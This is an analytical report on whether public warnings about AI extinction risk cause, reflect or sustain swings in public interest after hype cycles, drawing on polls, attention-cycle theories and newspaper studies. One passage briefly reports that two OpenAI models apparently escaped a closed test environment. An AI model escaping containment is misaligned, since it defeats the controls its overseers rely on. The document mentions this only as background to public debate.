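# Do public warnings about AI danger reflect or cause a fall in interest after a hype cycle?

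## The claim and four ways to explain it

Artificial intelligence became a subject of everyday conversation after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By May 2023, some of the scientists and executives building AI were publicly warning that it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. These existential-risk warnings have come in bursts since. Interest in AI has also risen and fallen several times, and people disagree about how the warnings and the level of interest are related.

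In an article that the trade site OODA Loop summarised, the technology journalist Will Douglas Heaven gave one short answer: "AI doom follows AI hype." Taken literally, this means only that warnings come after excitement. The stronger claim is that interest in AI falls after a burst of hype, that warnings and falls in interest coincide more often than they would by chance, and that one causes the other.

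The autumn of 2025 shows why somemight believe this. OpenAI's new model GPT-5 had disappointed many people in August, and on 1 October Fortune (2025) reported rising scepticism among customers and investors. The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out between the two. It is one of two publications that *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites as evidence of a "dramatic resurgence" of existential-risk claims that year. But the other, a forecast called "AI 2027", appeared in April, months before the disappointment, and a book takes more than a few weeks to write. The warnings may therefore have coincided with the disappointment without being caused by it.

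### What "interest" can mean

The answer also depends on what "interest" means. Public attention is how much people read, search for and talk about AI, whatever they think of it. Concern is how worried people say they are about AI, and enthusiasm is how excited or hopeful they say they are. Salience is how high people rank AI among the problems facing their country or the world. Use is whether and how often people use AI tools.

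Use of AI and enthusiasm for it can move in opposite directions. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of American adults who said they had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Pew Research Center surveys show a similar pattern over a longer period. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of adults who use ChatGPT at 18% in 2023 and 44% in February 2026, though Pew changed the question in the 2026 survey, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. But *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (Pew Research Center, 2026) shows that excitement is below its 2021 level in every age group. Whether interest in AI has fallen therefore depends on whether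 "interest" means enthusiasm or use.

The wording of a question matters too. Pew asks whether people are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, reports that in June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally both. This question cannot show concern and enthusiasm rising together, because each person gives only one answer. Quinnipiac asked about them separately, and 80% said they were at least somewhat concerned while 35% were at least somewhat excited. These add up to 115%, so at least 15% must be both.

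Salience is the hardest of the five to determine. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 that Roser cites, 73% of respondents were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Dossier's *The Midterms and AI's Credibility Problem*, an opinion piece on the American elections that November, argues that AI was not the main focus of the vote. That is one commentator's judgement and weak evidence, but it is consistent with the poll, since people can worry a good deal about something and still vote on other matters.

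Attention to AI is also different from attention to the warnings themselves. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared three resignation posts by safety researchers. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma's, on leaving Anthropic in February 2026, reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Jacob Coxon's, also on leaving Anthropic, passed 100 million within days in September 2026. These numbers measure the audience for a warning, not how much people were reading about AI in general, which could have been flat throughout.

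### Four explanations

Warnings may reflect a fall in interest. When ordinary AI news stops drawing an audience, founders, campaigners and commentators who want one say something more frightening. James A. Lewis describes part of this mechanism in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute. He writes that scary stories draw larger audiences than happy ones, and that companies and commentators who exploit this have produced a "self-reinforcing cycle of warnings". In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, similarly describes fear as an inexpensive way to get people talking about a company.

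But neither of them ties the behaviour to *fading* interest. Ng describes people who start with mild statements, get some attention or praise for them, and grow more alarmist as a result. That would increase warnings while attention is plentiful. A constant wish for attention can't explain the timing of warnings, so the explanation must also assume that people try harder for attention once it is scarce. If they do, attention should fall before warnings increase, steep falls should bring more warnings than shallow ones, and warnings should be rare at the height of a boom. If hype faded and hardly anyone issued warnings, that would count against the explanation. The extinction warnings of spring 2023 already seem to count against it, since they came when, according to CJR's *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, news coverage of chatbots seemed unlikely to cool off soon.

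Warnings could also cause the fall in interest. People may tire of a topic they hear about constantly (issue fatigue), look away from a message because it frightens them, or stop believing the speakers. Ioan Marc Jones, a freelance writer, makes the last argument in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (2026), a piece for a campaign against AI. He argues that inflated warnings leave citizens unsure what to believe and suspicious of whatever comes next. The Irish Times' *Using fear to sell AI is a bad idea* (2024) contends instead that constant talk of the technology's power primes early users for disappointment, because they expect a chatbot that might end civilisation to be impressive. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the warnings, argued in Techdirt's *2024* that panic about AI had flooded public debate and led to a backlash against the people spreading it.

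All of these require warnings to increase first and interest to fall afterwards, by more than it falls after a comparable boom without warnings. But they differ in which kind of interest should fall. Fatigue and avoidance should reduce attention to AI as a whole. Disappointment should lower enthusiasm among users. Lost credibility should shrink the audience for later warnings, even if attention to AI holds up. Of Lichtenberg's three posts, the drop in views from Leike to Sharma fits that last prediction, though the counts cover different lengths of time, but Coxon's hundred million views do not fit it.

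A third explanation is that warnings sustain interest. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that an extinction warning can also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts and spreads a technology's inflated claims about itself. The Batch extends the idea to investors, arguing that a technology that could destroy the world must be worth a great deal. If this view is right, a burst of warnings should raise attention or slow its decline, and the effect should last. A spike that disappears within a week would be weak evidence, since almost any dramatic news can cause one. Attention should also fall faster than usual when hype fades and nobody issues warnings.

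Olson (2026), in *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch", but adds that by April 2026 talk of extinction had gone out of fashion and technology leaders had moved on to predicting job losses. Five months later, Coxon's post spread worldwide. Either the old pitch had quickly become effective again, or something other than the pitch had changed.

A third factor might drive both warnings and attention. When a new model comes out, or an AI system does something alarming in a test, researchers who were already worried speak up, and the public starts reading about AI for the same reason. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) presents the September 2026 argument against the background of a year of leaps in what AI systems could do on their own, in hacking and in AI research. Lichtenberg mentions a July 2026 open letter in which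 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing development, after two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed test environment. If this explanation is right, the event should come first, and warnings and attention should follow soon after, in either order. A burst of warnings with no event should have little effect on attention, and an event should draw attention even if nobody warns. When nothing new happens, warnings and attention should both subside.

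Lichtenberg's own candidate for a common cause is the American public's anger at data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Polls began to show majority opposition in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned and well before Coxon did. This anger may explain why one post had a hundred times the audience of a very similar one. It doesn't explain why Coxon wrote his post, and a common cause would have to explain both. Lichtenberg also raises the possibility of an "availability cascade", a term from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein for a process in which a belief seems more plausible each time people hear it repeated. An event may start a cascade and the warnings may then sustain it, which would combine two of the explanations.

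| Explanation | What moves first | After a burst of warnings | When hype fades and nobody warns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings reflect a fall in interest | Attention falls, then warnings increase | No particular change; the fall may simply go on | This should hardly ever happen |
| Warnings cause the fall | Warnings increase, then attention falls | Attention falls further than after a similar peak without warnings | Attention holds up better |
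| Warnings sustain interest | Warnings increase, then attention rises or stops falling | Attention stays above its earlier path | Attention falls faster |
| A common cause moves both | A model or incident, then warnings and attention together | No change beyond what the event itself explains | Attention falls at its usual rate |

The table uses attention as its measure because it is the one people can track week by week. If warnings cluster near a peak, attention will usually be lower afterwards whatever the warnings do, so the fall doesn't show that they caused it. In the hype cycle described by the consultancy Gartner, expectations rise, collapse and partly recover. In Anthony Downs's 1972 issue-attention cycle, the public discovers a problem and then loses interest. Neither decline requires warnings. The useful comparison is therefore between peaks with warnings and peaks without them.

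A common cause can also be hard to detect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that people inside the large AI companies work with models that the public has not seen. An employee may sound an alarm about a model before its release. In the data, the warning would then come before the surge of attention and appear to have caused it, even though the model caused both.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Warnings might raise attention for a month but tire their audience over three years. A company might use fear to attract investors while one of its employees resigns because of sincere concern about the danger.

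### Why "fear-mongering" is a contested word

Critics often call these warnings fear-mongering. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* applies the term to a 2023 article by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critic Tristan Harris. When industry leaders signed a one-sentence statement on extinction that May, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quoted a reply calling it "self-serving hype".

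The label combines two accusations, that the danger is exaggerated and that the speaker knows it or stands to gain, and each needs its own evidence. Lewis treats the exaggeration as settled. He writes that the question is not whether the warnings are right, "since they are not", and then asks why people issue them. A reader who doubts that premise has no reason to move on to motives. Ng lists many motives but concedes that those behind any specific person's actions "are hard to guess". According to Axios, people inside the companies regard the danger as a plain fact about their work, while outside critics see the warnings as hypocrisy or marketing.

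The accusers don't share a cause either. Jones writes for a campaign called Pull the Plug. The Dossier piece is "unapologetically pro-AI" and complains that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is frightening the public away from a good product. President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Jones and the Dossier piece largely agree about the people giving the warnings, but Jones thinks the warnings help the industry and the Dossier piece argues that they hurt it.

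A warning's truth, its speaker's sincerity and its effect on public interest are separate matters. People can lose interest in an honest, accurate warning and follow a cynical one for years. Kuran and Sunstein's cascade works equally well on true and false claims, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right, as Lichtenberg observes, or that he was wrong. "Warning" is the better word because it leaves these questions open.

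### Dates, November 2022 to December 2026

- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- January–February 2023: online news coverage of ChatGPT takes off, as CJR found, while Microsoft and Google announce chatbots of their own.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4, a more capable model.
- 22 March 2023: an open letter calls for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems.
- May 2023: Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, leaves Google to speak freely about the risks.
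- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes the one-sentence statement on extinction.
- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days.
- May 2024: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike resign.
- Summer 2024: Goldman Sachs calls generative AI "overhyped", one of several signs of cooling in Fortune (2024).
- April 2025: "AI 2027" appears.
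- August 2025: OpenAI releases GPT-5; safety advocates in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* later dismiss the resulting talk of a bubble as a speed bump.
- September 2025: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appears.
- February 2026: Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic.
- July 2026: more than 1,100 employees of AI companies sign the letter on pacing development.
- September 2026: Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic, and his post passes 100 million views.
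- September 2026: technology leaders sign an agreement at the White House to police themselves.
- November 2026: the United States holds its midterm elections.
- Late 2026: Meta's AI chief writes that "Superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports.
- 2 December 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders calls AI a "national emergency", according to TechCentral.ie's *Time to take the emotion out of the great AI debate*.

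## Theories of why attention to a technology rises and falls

Public attention to most subjects eventually falls, and several theories describe how. Most of these theories are older than AI chatbots, and they differ on what part warnings play.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) argued that the American public rarely concentrates on one domestic problem for long, even if the problem is serious and unsolved. His main example was the environment. Public interest in it had surged in the few years before he wrote, much faster than the environment itself had changed. He proposed that such problems pass through five stages.

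In the pre-problem stage, the harm already exists and some experts or campaigners are alarmed, but most people aren't paying attention. Downs thought conditions were usually far worse at this stage than by the time the public noticed.

In the second stage, people suddenly discover the problem, often because of a dramatic event, and are alarmed by it but optimistic that society can fix it quickly. Polls show how fast this discovery happened with pollution. Gallup twice gave Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should attend to. According to Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern*, a review of polls up to 1977, 17% chose air and water pollution in 1965 and 53% in April 1970, just after the first Earth Day.

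In the third stage, people realise that a solution would require money and sacrifice. Downs put more weight on sacrifice, because many problems come from arrangements that benefit millions of people. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, for example, but people keep buying them because they make travel easy. Technology can sometimes remove the harm without taking away the benefit, but Downs thought Americans assumed this far too often.

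In the fourth stage, interest gradually declines. Some people are discouraged by how hard the problem is to solve. Others find it threatening and avoid thinking about it, a reaction that psychologists also study in experiments on fear appeals (messages that describe a threat to change attitudes or behaviour). Others are bored, and most people feel some mixture of the three. By this time another issue has usually reached its own second stage, and its novelty draws attention away.

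The fifth stage is a long period of lower attention with occasional revivals. It differs from the first stage because the agencies, laws and programmes that the public demanded usually survive. Downs therefore expected problems that had been through the cycle to get more attention, on average, than those the public had never discovered.

Gupta (2015) describes these stages as the most recognised part of Downs's model, but Downs also listed three conditions for a problem to go through the cycle. First, the problem should hurt a minority much more than it hurts everyone else. Human extinction from AI doesn't clearly meet this condition, because it would kill everyone if it happened and has hurt nobody so far. Second, the problem should come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. Extinction from AI meets this condition, since AI companies and their users benefit from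 the technology. Third, the problem should lack exciting qualities, or have lost them. Whether extinction from AI meets this condition depends on how often a new model or incident makes news. The model therefore gives only a weak reason to expect public attention to this particular danger to follow the cycle.

### How well the cycle fits the evidence

Downs based the model on his own impressions of public life, so later researchers had to find something to measure. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) used reorganisations of the US federal government. Peters and Hogwood coded 2,071 events from the government's official manual, covering March 1933 to July 1982, in which the government created, abolished or replaced an organisation.

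Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. Environmental policy had the most concentrated peak, with 67% of its events in the 1970s. Natural resources had two peaks, with 26% of its events in the 1930s and 29% in the 1970s, but only 8% in the 1950s. This supports the idea that political activity comes in waves, though not every area had just one.

Peters and Hogwood also tested Downs's claim that a problem keeps more attention after its peak than it had before. In five policy areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade. This result is weaker than it looks because the "1930s" in their data covers less than seven years and the "1970s" runs until mid-1982. In events per year, transportation falls from about 2.2 before its 1960s peak to about 1.8 afterwards, though defence and welfare still clearly rise. Decade-long totals of government reorganisations are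 also too coarse to show a burst of public attention that lasts a few months.

Opinion polls come closer to measuring what Downs described, and they show that salience and concern can move in opposite directions. After 1970, Americans largely stopped naming pollution when pollsters asked them for the country's biggest problems. But Resources for the Future reports that the share who called air pollution "very serious" when asked about it directly rose from 34% in 1973 to 66% in late 1976, and the share for water pollution rose from 40% to 67%.

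The same polls help to separate Downs's reasons for the decline in interest. Resources for the Future attributes the decline to the rise of other issues, such as unemployment and the cost of living, and to thin news coverage of the environment after 1972, which fits his point about competition. The evidence for his point about cost is weaker. In 1977, after the country had spent billions on pollution control, 68% of respondents preferred higher prices and taxes to a dirtier environment, up from 60% two years earlier. But when the cost was jobs, 42% chose to expand production and 29% chose to reduce pollution greatly. Cost may therefore have put some people off, but there is little sign that it made the public as a whole lose interest.

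Downs's theory might have allowed for the lasting concern. Power Line, a conservative blog, notes that Downs expected the environmental cycle to last longer than most. But he gave no fixed length for any stage, so it is hard to say what length would have proved him wrong.

News coverage behaves more predictably. *Mass Shootings, Gun Control, and Short Attention Spans* (The Monkey Cage, 2012) quotes the political scientist Danny Hayes, who describes how coverage surges after a shooting or natural disaster, then declines unless new events bring journalists back. Public concern then moves elsewhere too. On this account, new events keep a subject in the news. AI has had an unusually steady supply of them, which may be why attention to it has revived so often.

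Nisbet and Huge (2006) observed in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* that many studies had found waves in coverage, but few had specified or tested a theory to explain them.

Some writers give warnings a larger role than Downs did. GlobeScan's *Enough of the Doom and Gloom* (2014), a commentary by a polling firm, concluded that negative discussion had "turned off the public" from environmental issues. But the explanation it gave was that most people couldn't yet see the consequences and discounted harms far in the future. It also reported that the share of people in China who saw a "very serious" problem rose from 50% in 2013 to 57% in 2014, as the country's air pollution got worse. Both points suggest that visible harm mattered more than the tone of the discussion.

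Donella Meadows, an environmental scientist who had herself warned about the limits of economic growth, blamed journalists (Meadows 1995). She described reporters pushing extremists to make dramatic statements, then printing those statements as headlines. Once everyone was frightened, the same reporters looked for doubters and wrote about the backlash. In this account, the warnings come before the fall in interest, but journalists' search for a new angle causes both.

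### Gartner's hype cycle

Gartner's curve, which the consultancy has used since 1995, applies to technologies rather than social problems. After a trigger, such as a breakthrough or a product launch, expectations climb to a "peak of inflated expectations". Products then fail to do what people had hoped, and expectations drop into a "trough of disillusionment". As users learn what the technology is good for, the curve climbs again and levels off at a "plateau of productivity".

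Gartner's hype cycle curve is supposed to show how expectations compare with a technology's real maturity. Gartner's analysts decide where each technology sits on the curve, and its height has no unit. Gartner has labelled the vertical axis "visibility" in some years and "expectations" in others. Visibility is close to public attention and expectations are close to enthusiasm, and the two don't always move together.

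Researchers have been sceptical of the hype cycle. Arie Rip, a scholar of technology and society, treated the curve in 2006 as a "folk theory", a pattern that practitioners believe in without having tested it. *Ask Me Anything!*, Bareis's study of how ChatGPT came to be hyped, repeats the criticism that the curve has no empirical basis. In 2024 The Economist traced past technologies and estimated that perhaps a fifth of them went through the whole sequence of excitement, disappointment and wide use. Many others spread without a slump. Of those that did slump, it estimated that six in ten never recovered.

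People who remember the internet companies of the late 1990s may find the curve more convincing than these figures justify, because the internet recovered and technologies that failed for good are easier to forget. A slump in enthusiasm for AI therefore wouldn't show whether a recovery is coming or AI was a fad.

Where the curve does apply, it gives a simple reason for interest to fall: people tried the product and it disappointed them.

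### Promises and warnings as ways to recruit support

The sociology of expectations studies how statements about the future affect what people do in the present. For example, a company may promise that its unfinished product will transform an industry. Before anyone knows whether the promise is true, investors provide money, engineers join, competitors start similar projects because they can't risk being left behind, and governments start to treat the technology as important.

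A warning can work in the same way. People who believe that a technology could be catastrophic have a reason to fund safety research, regulate the industry or support a company that presents itself as careful. Bareis (2026) argues in *Ask Me Anything*, the published version of the study, that hype often alternates between salvation and doom, with calls to act before it is too late. In February 2023, for example, Sam Altman called the transition to superintelligence perhaps the most "hopeful, and scary" project in history. Lee Vinsel uses the term "criti-hype" for a related pattern, in which critics repeat an industry's claims.

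Bareis studied company websites, public comments by prominent technology figures and New York Times articles from November 2022 to August 2024. These sources can show that promises and warnings often appeared together, but not that the warnings increased attention.

Bareis also claims that the people who drive hype don't care whether what they say is true, but public statements are poor evidence for that. The study's prominent figures include company heads such as Altman and scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton, who has left Google. Their statements could have attracted support in similar ways even if their motives were very different.

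The theory is less clear about when recruitment stops working. The communication scholar Devon Powers, whose definition Bareis starts from, holds that hype ends in "a crisis of value". Bareis replies that somebody always profits, even as the hype fades. Either view could be true of AI, but neither specifies when interest falls or by how much.

### Moral panics and technology panics

The sociologist Stanley Cohen made "moral panic" a standard term with a 1972 book about the British reaction to fights between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, in seaside towns in the 1960s. Newspapers exaggerated the violence, and the police and courts responded to the exaggerated version. The young people involved became symbols of national decline, though the alarm later faded. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda later proposed five signs of a moral panic: concern, hostility towards a group, broad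 agreement that the threat is real, a reaction out of proportion to the threat, and volatility, meaning that the alarm appears and disappears quickly.

Disproportion is hard to establish for AI. Cohen could compare newspaper reports with the damage in the towns, but nobody can yet compare warnings of extinction with the outcome, and the size of the danger is the point in dispute. Anyone who calls the warnings a moral panic is therefore assuming that the danger is small. Volatility is easier to check, but people can also lose interest quickly in a real threat.

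The psychologist Amy Orben avoids part of this difficulty in a 2020 article, "The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics", which describes a cycle of four stages. First, a new technology spreads and people worry about its effects, especially on children. Second, politicians come under pressure and turn to scientists for an answer. Third, the scientists start almost from scratch, because research on earlier technologies left them no general theory to build on. Fourth, another technology arrives while the evidence is still too thin to guide policy, and people start to worry about the new technology instead.

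Orben mainly objects that the cycle wastes research. People can stop worrying about radio because television has arrived, even though nobody has established whether radio did any harm. AI may fit poorly with the last stage of her cycle, in which worry moves to a new technology. Companies keep releasing more capable systems that are still called AI, so a new model can restart the worry about AI itself.

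The "Tech Panic Cycle", described in 2023 by Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that favours light regulation, is much more dismissive of the people who warn. In the extract published by the Genetic Literacy Project, panic subsides and the media gradually lose interest as people become familiar with a new tool and realise that "alarmists" exaggerated the risks. Only the alarmists remain, and they issue occasional, less appealing warnings until they move on to another technology. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of existential-risk campaigners, has told a similar story about AI.

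The panic cycle assumes that as people become familiar with a technology, they will find that the warnings about it were exaggerated. But if the technology is dangerous, they could discover that instead. So far, Americans' use of AI and their pessimism about it have risen together, which doesn't fit the expectation that familiarity calms fears. Because the cycle has no timetable, a defender could respond in any year that the panic hasn't peaked yet.

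The last part of the Tech Panic Cycle does contain a useful idea, which is that warnings can become a larger share of the discussion without becoming more frequent. Suppose that a hundred people write about AI during a boom, ten of them to warn about extinction. When the boom ends, eighty of the others stop and all ten keep going. Warnings have risen from a tenth of the discussion to half of it, and an observer could conclude that warnings increase when interest falls. To test whether they do, researchers have to measure the number of warnings as well as their share of the discussion.

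### What past false alarms show

People often cite earlier panics as a reason to dismiss warnings about AI. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, a sceptical history of such predictions, lists fears that aerial bombing, nuclear fallout, overpopulation and resource depletion would destroy civilisation, none of which came true. But the essay concedes that each prediction rests on its own reasoning and should be judged separately. A false alarm about overpopulation is very weak evidence about whether engineers can control a highly capable AI system.

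If most confident forecasts of technological disaster have been wrong, that is some reason to ask for good arguments before believing another one. How much the record counts depends on how similar the past cases are to warnings about AI, and many of the usual examples aren't very similar. Some Victorian doctors, for instance, thought that railway travel could drive passengers mad, a much smaller danger than human extinction. Palladium itself finds no popular fear that technology would destroy civilisation until after the First World War. The record also can't include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

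Some alarms also look false because people acted on them. The Y2K bug was a flaw in older software that stored years as two digits and so could not distinguish 2000 from 1900. Programmers spent years repairing it, and when 1 January 2000 passed quietly, many people concluded there had never been a problem. Other predictions were partly right. Politicians in the 1930s feared that aerial bombing would wipe out European civilisation, which survived even though bombing destroyed large parts of many cities.

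### What the theories predict about AI warnings

None of these theories gives much support to the idea that warnings reflect a fall in interest. In Downs's theory, experts worry before the public discovers a problem, and the public becomes alarmed while interest is rising. The nearest thing to support is a case from the Y2K campaign. Utne Reader's *Leaders on Y2K Preparedness Gloomy Over Drop in Public Interest* describes community organisers who hoped that US Senate hearings would revive public interest after it had dropped. So campaigners do notice when their audience shrinks and try to win it back, but the case doesn't show that their claims became more frightening as a result.

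Downs partly supports the idea that warnings cause the fall, because he lists boredom and avoidance among the reasons for the decline. The Tech Panic Cycle supports a different version, in which exaggerated warnings lose credibility as people get to know the technology. Gartner's curve counts against both, because on that account disappointment with the product is enough to lower expectations.

The sociology of expectations gives the strongest support to the idea that warnings sustain interest. Palladium adds a historical example, though it is only one writer's interpretation. The example is nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause famine. Palladium argues that public fear of it faded mostly because the Cold War and the disarmament campaigns ended and the media stopped raising the subject, and less because of flaws in the climate models. If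 that is right, people keep worrying about a danger partly because others remind them of it. But the end of the Cold War also made nuclear war seem less likely, which would have reduced both the campaigning and the fear.

Hayes's account of news coverage best fits the idea that warnings and interest have a common cause, because events bring attention and it fades without them. Dramatic events play a similar role in Downs's theory, as do new technologies in Orben's. Moral panic theory combines a common cause with the idea that warnings sustain interest, at least briefly, because an event starts the alarm and press coverage amplifies it.

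Several of the theories could also fit almost any pattern in the data. Downs's model allows stages of any length and revivals after the decline, so it would fit either a new surge of attention to AI or a long silence. Someone using Gartner's curve can call any fall the trough and any rise the recovery. The sociology of expectations can explain continued interest as the result of successful recruiting and a collapse as the result of promising too much. The theories' more specific claims are easier to test. It would count against Downs's model if people who lost interest in AI never mentioned cost, boredom, fear or a more pressing issue. It would count against the Tech Panic Cycle if regular users of AI became more worried the longer they used it.

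## What news archives and search records show, 1986 to 2025

Newspaper archives hold the longest record of attention to AI. They span two long falls in coverage and the rises around them, so researchers can check whether warnings about losing control of AI were common when interest fell. Editors choose what to print, though, and may print more or less about AI than readers want. Search records are a closer measure of people's own curiosity, but they cover fewer years and are easy to misread.

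### The fall that began in 1987

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected more than 3 million New York Times articles from January 1986 to mid-2016. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", more than 8,000 in all, and paid three online workers to rate each one. The workers scored how closely each paragraph related to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked which hopes and concerns it mentioned from a fixed list that included better healthcare, job losses, slow progress and loss of human control.

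Fast and Horvitz measured attention as the share of the newspaper's articles each year that were about AI. This share began to fall in 1987 and reached its lowest point in 1995. The fall started with an "AI winter", the field's name for a period when backers are disappointed by the technology and stop investing.

Complaints about slow progress peaked in 1988. An article from that time described an industry in retreat because it had failed to deliver on its promise of machines that could recognise objects or reason like people. The share of AI articles that discussed loss of control in the 1980s was less than a third of what it was in the years before 2016.

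Coverage of AI therefore fell for about eight years with far fewer warnings than came later. Warnings might speed up a fall, but they clearly aren't necessary for one. The episode also counts against the idea that fading interest produces warnings, and it fits Gartner's hype cycle much better. Eight years of fading interest should have given people who wanted an audience plenty of reason to say something frightening, but Fast and Horvitz describe no surge of such claims.

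The episode also fits the idea that warnings sustain interest, since few people warned as the hype faded, and attention fell a long way. But it is only one case, and showing whether warnings would have slowed the fall would require a similar slump in which people did warn.

Workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, so a handful of articles could change the figure for any single year. The category also covered scenarios from films such as *Ex Machina*, so it may have counted film reviews as well as warnings. Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if just one of the three workers had chosen it. When they checked this rule on another concern, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two votes removed the errors but missed 41% of the real cases. A more than threefold rise is large enough to stand out from this noise,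 but smaller changes may not be.

Newspapers also record only the warnings that journalists choose to print. If editors lost interest in AI after 1987, they may have ignored researchers' warnings along with other AI news. The archive can show that readers saw few warnings in those years. That matters for judging whether warnings drove readers away, but the archive is weaker evidence of how many warnings people tried to issue.

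### The rise from 2009

Coverage began to rise sharply in late 2009. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but they point to two developments shortly before it. Neural networks, the technique behind most current AI, had started to do well on language and perception, and a front-page story had discussed a meeting that Horvitz helped lead at Asilomar in California on the long-term future of AI. A Times article from that year described computer scientists who were "impressed and alarmed" by recent advances and were debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control.

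The longest rise in the record began soon after both a technical advance and a prominent warning. Technical advances would explain both the warning and the rise well, because they alarmed the scientists and gave newspapers more to write about. The warning may also have added some coverage. It probably did not reflect a fall in interest, because the previous fall had ended fourteen years earlier.

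The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control then grew to more than three times its level in the 1980s. The total number of AI articles was also rising, so the number that mentioned loss of control must have grown even faster than the share. Warnings and attention therefore rose together for several years, and the larger share wasn't just the result of a decline in other coverage.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years, and both groups grew rapidly after 2009. Concern that AI would take jobs also increased sharply. By 2015, the Times was publishing more about AI overall, including more about its dangers.

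One newspaper may not represent the public, so Fast and Horvitz looked for the same trend on Reddit, a large discussion site. They used their labelled Times paragraphs to train a program to recognise talk of losing control, and ran it on posts from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned artificial intelligence. It classified about 80% of a sample of 100 posts correctly. The share of posts that talked of losing control rose much as it had in the newspaper. This supports the Times finding because Reddit's users aren't journalists, though many of them were presumably reading the same news.

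### The dip before ChatGPT

The rise was interrupted. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) counted articles with AI as a main subject in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from 2010 to 2024. There were very few until 2015. The number grew from about 2016, peaked in 2019, and then declined unevenly until ChatGPT set off a much larger surge in 2023. Nguyen and Hekman, who also studied English-language newspapers, put the peak in 2018.

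Vicsek and colleagues then had three graduate students code the content of 208 articles from July 2021 to June 2022, near the end of the dip. The most common criticism, in 53% of the articles, was that AI had limits or didn't work well. The coders also looked for "hype rhetoric", meaning grand claims about a coming revolution, and "disappointment rhetoric", meaning statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. Most articles had neither, but disappointment rhetoric was more common than hype rhetoric. One example of disappointment rhetoric was a New York Times article about Watson, an IBM system that beat human champions on the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but then fell short of the company's plans for it.

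Only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and just five mentioned massive job losses. The second fall therefore resembles the first, with shrinking coverage, articles about unmet promises, and almost no warnings about extinction in these newspapers.

This case is weaker than the first in some respects. The students coded only one year, so the newspapers may have printed more warnings in 2019 or 2020, when the decline began. The figures are also article counts, not shares of everything published. Covid-19 dominated the news from early 2020 and may have displaced AI along with many other subjects, which would be an example of the competition between issues that Downs described. Coverage stayed well above its level in the early 2010s, so the fall was much gentler than an AI winter.

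Warnings may still reflect falling interest if the dip from 2019 to 2022 was too gentle to give people much reason to panic, but that doesn't explain the years after 1987.

### ChatGPT and the first wave of warnings

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 changed both the amount and the content of news coverage of AI. For *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, published from six months before the release to six months after it. The articles came from 18 of the world's most visited free English-language news sites, including the BBC, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. The paper's summary gives a tenfold increase in coverage, but a safer figure is about 6.4 times, based on the monthly averages in the results, which rose from 132 articles before the release to 842 after it.

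Ryazanov and colleagues used software that sorts phrases by the type of situation they describe, such as a warning or someone being at risk. The share of articles with at least one danger-related phrase rose from 37.7% before the release to 44.8% after it. Combined with the monthly averages, this implies that such articles rose from roughly 300 a month to 2,260, more than seven times as many. But more than half of the additional articles contained no danger-related phrase.

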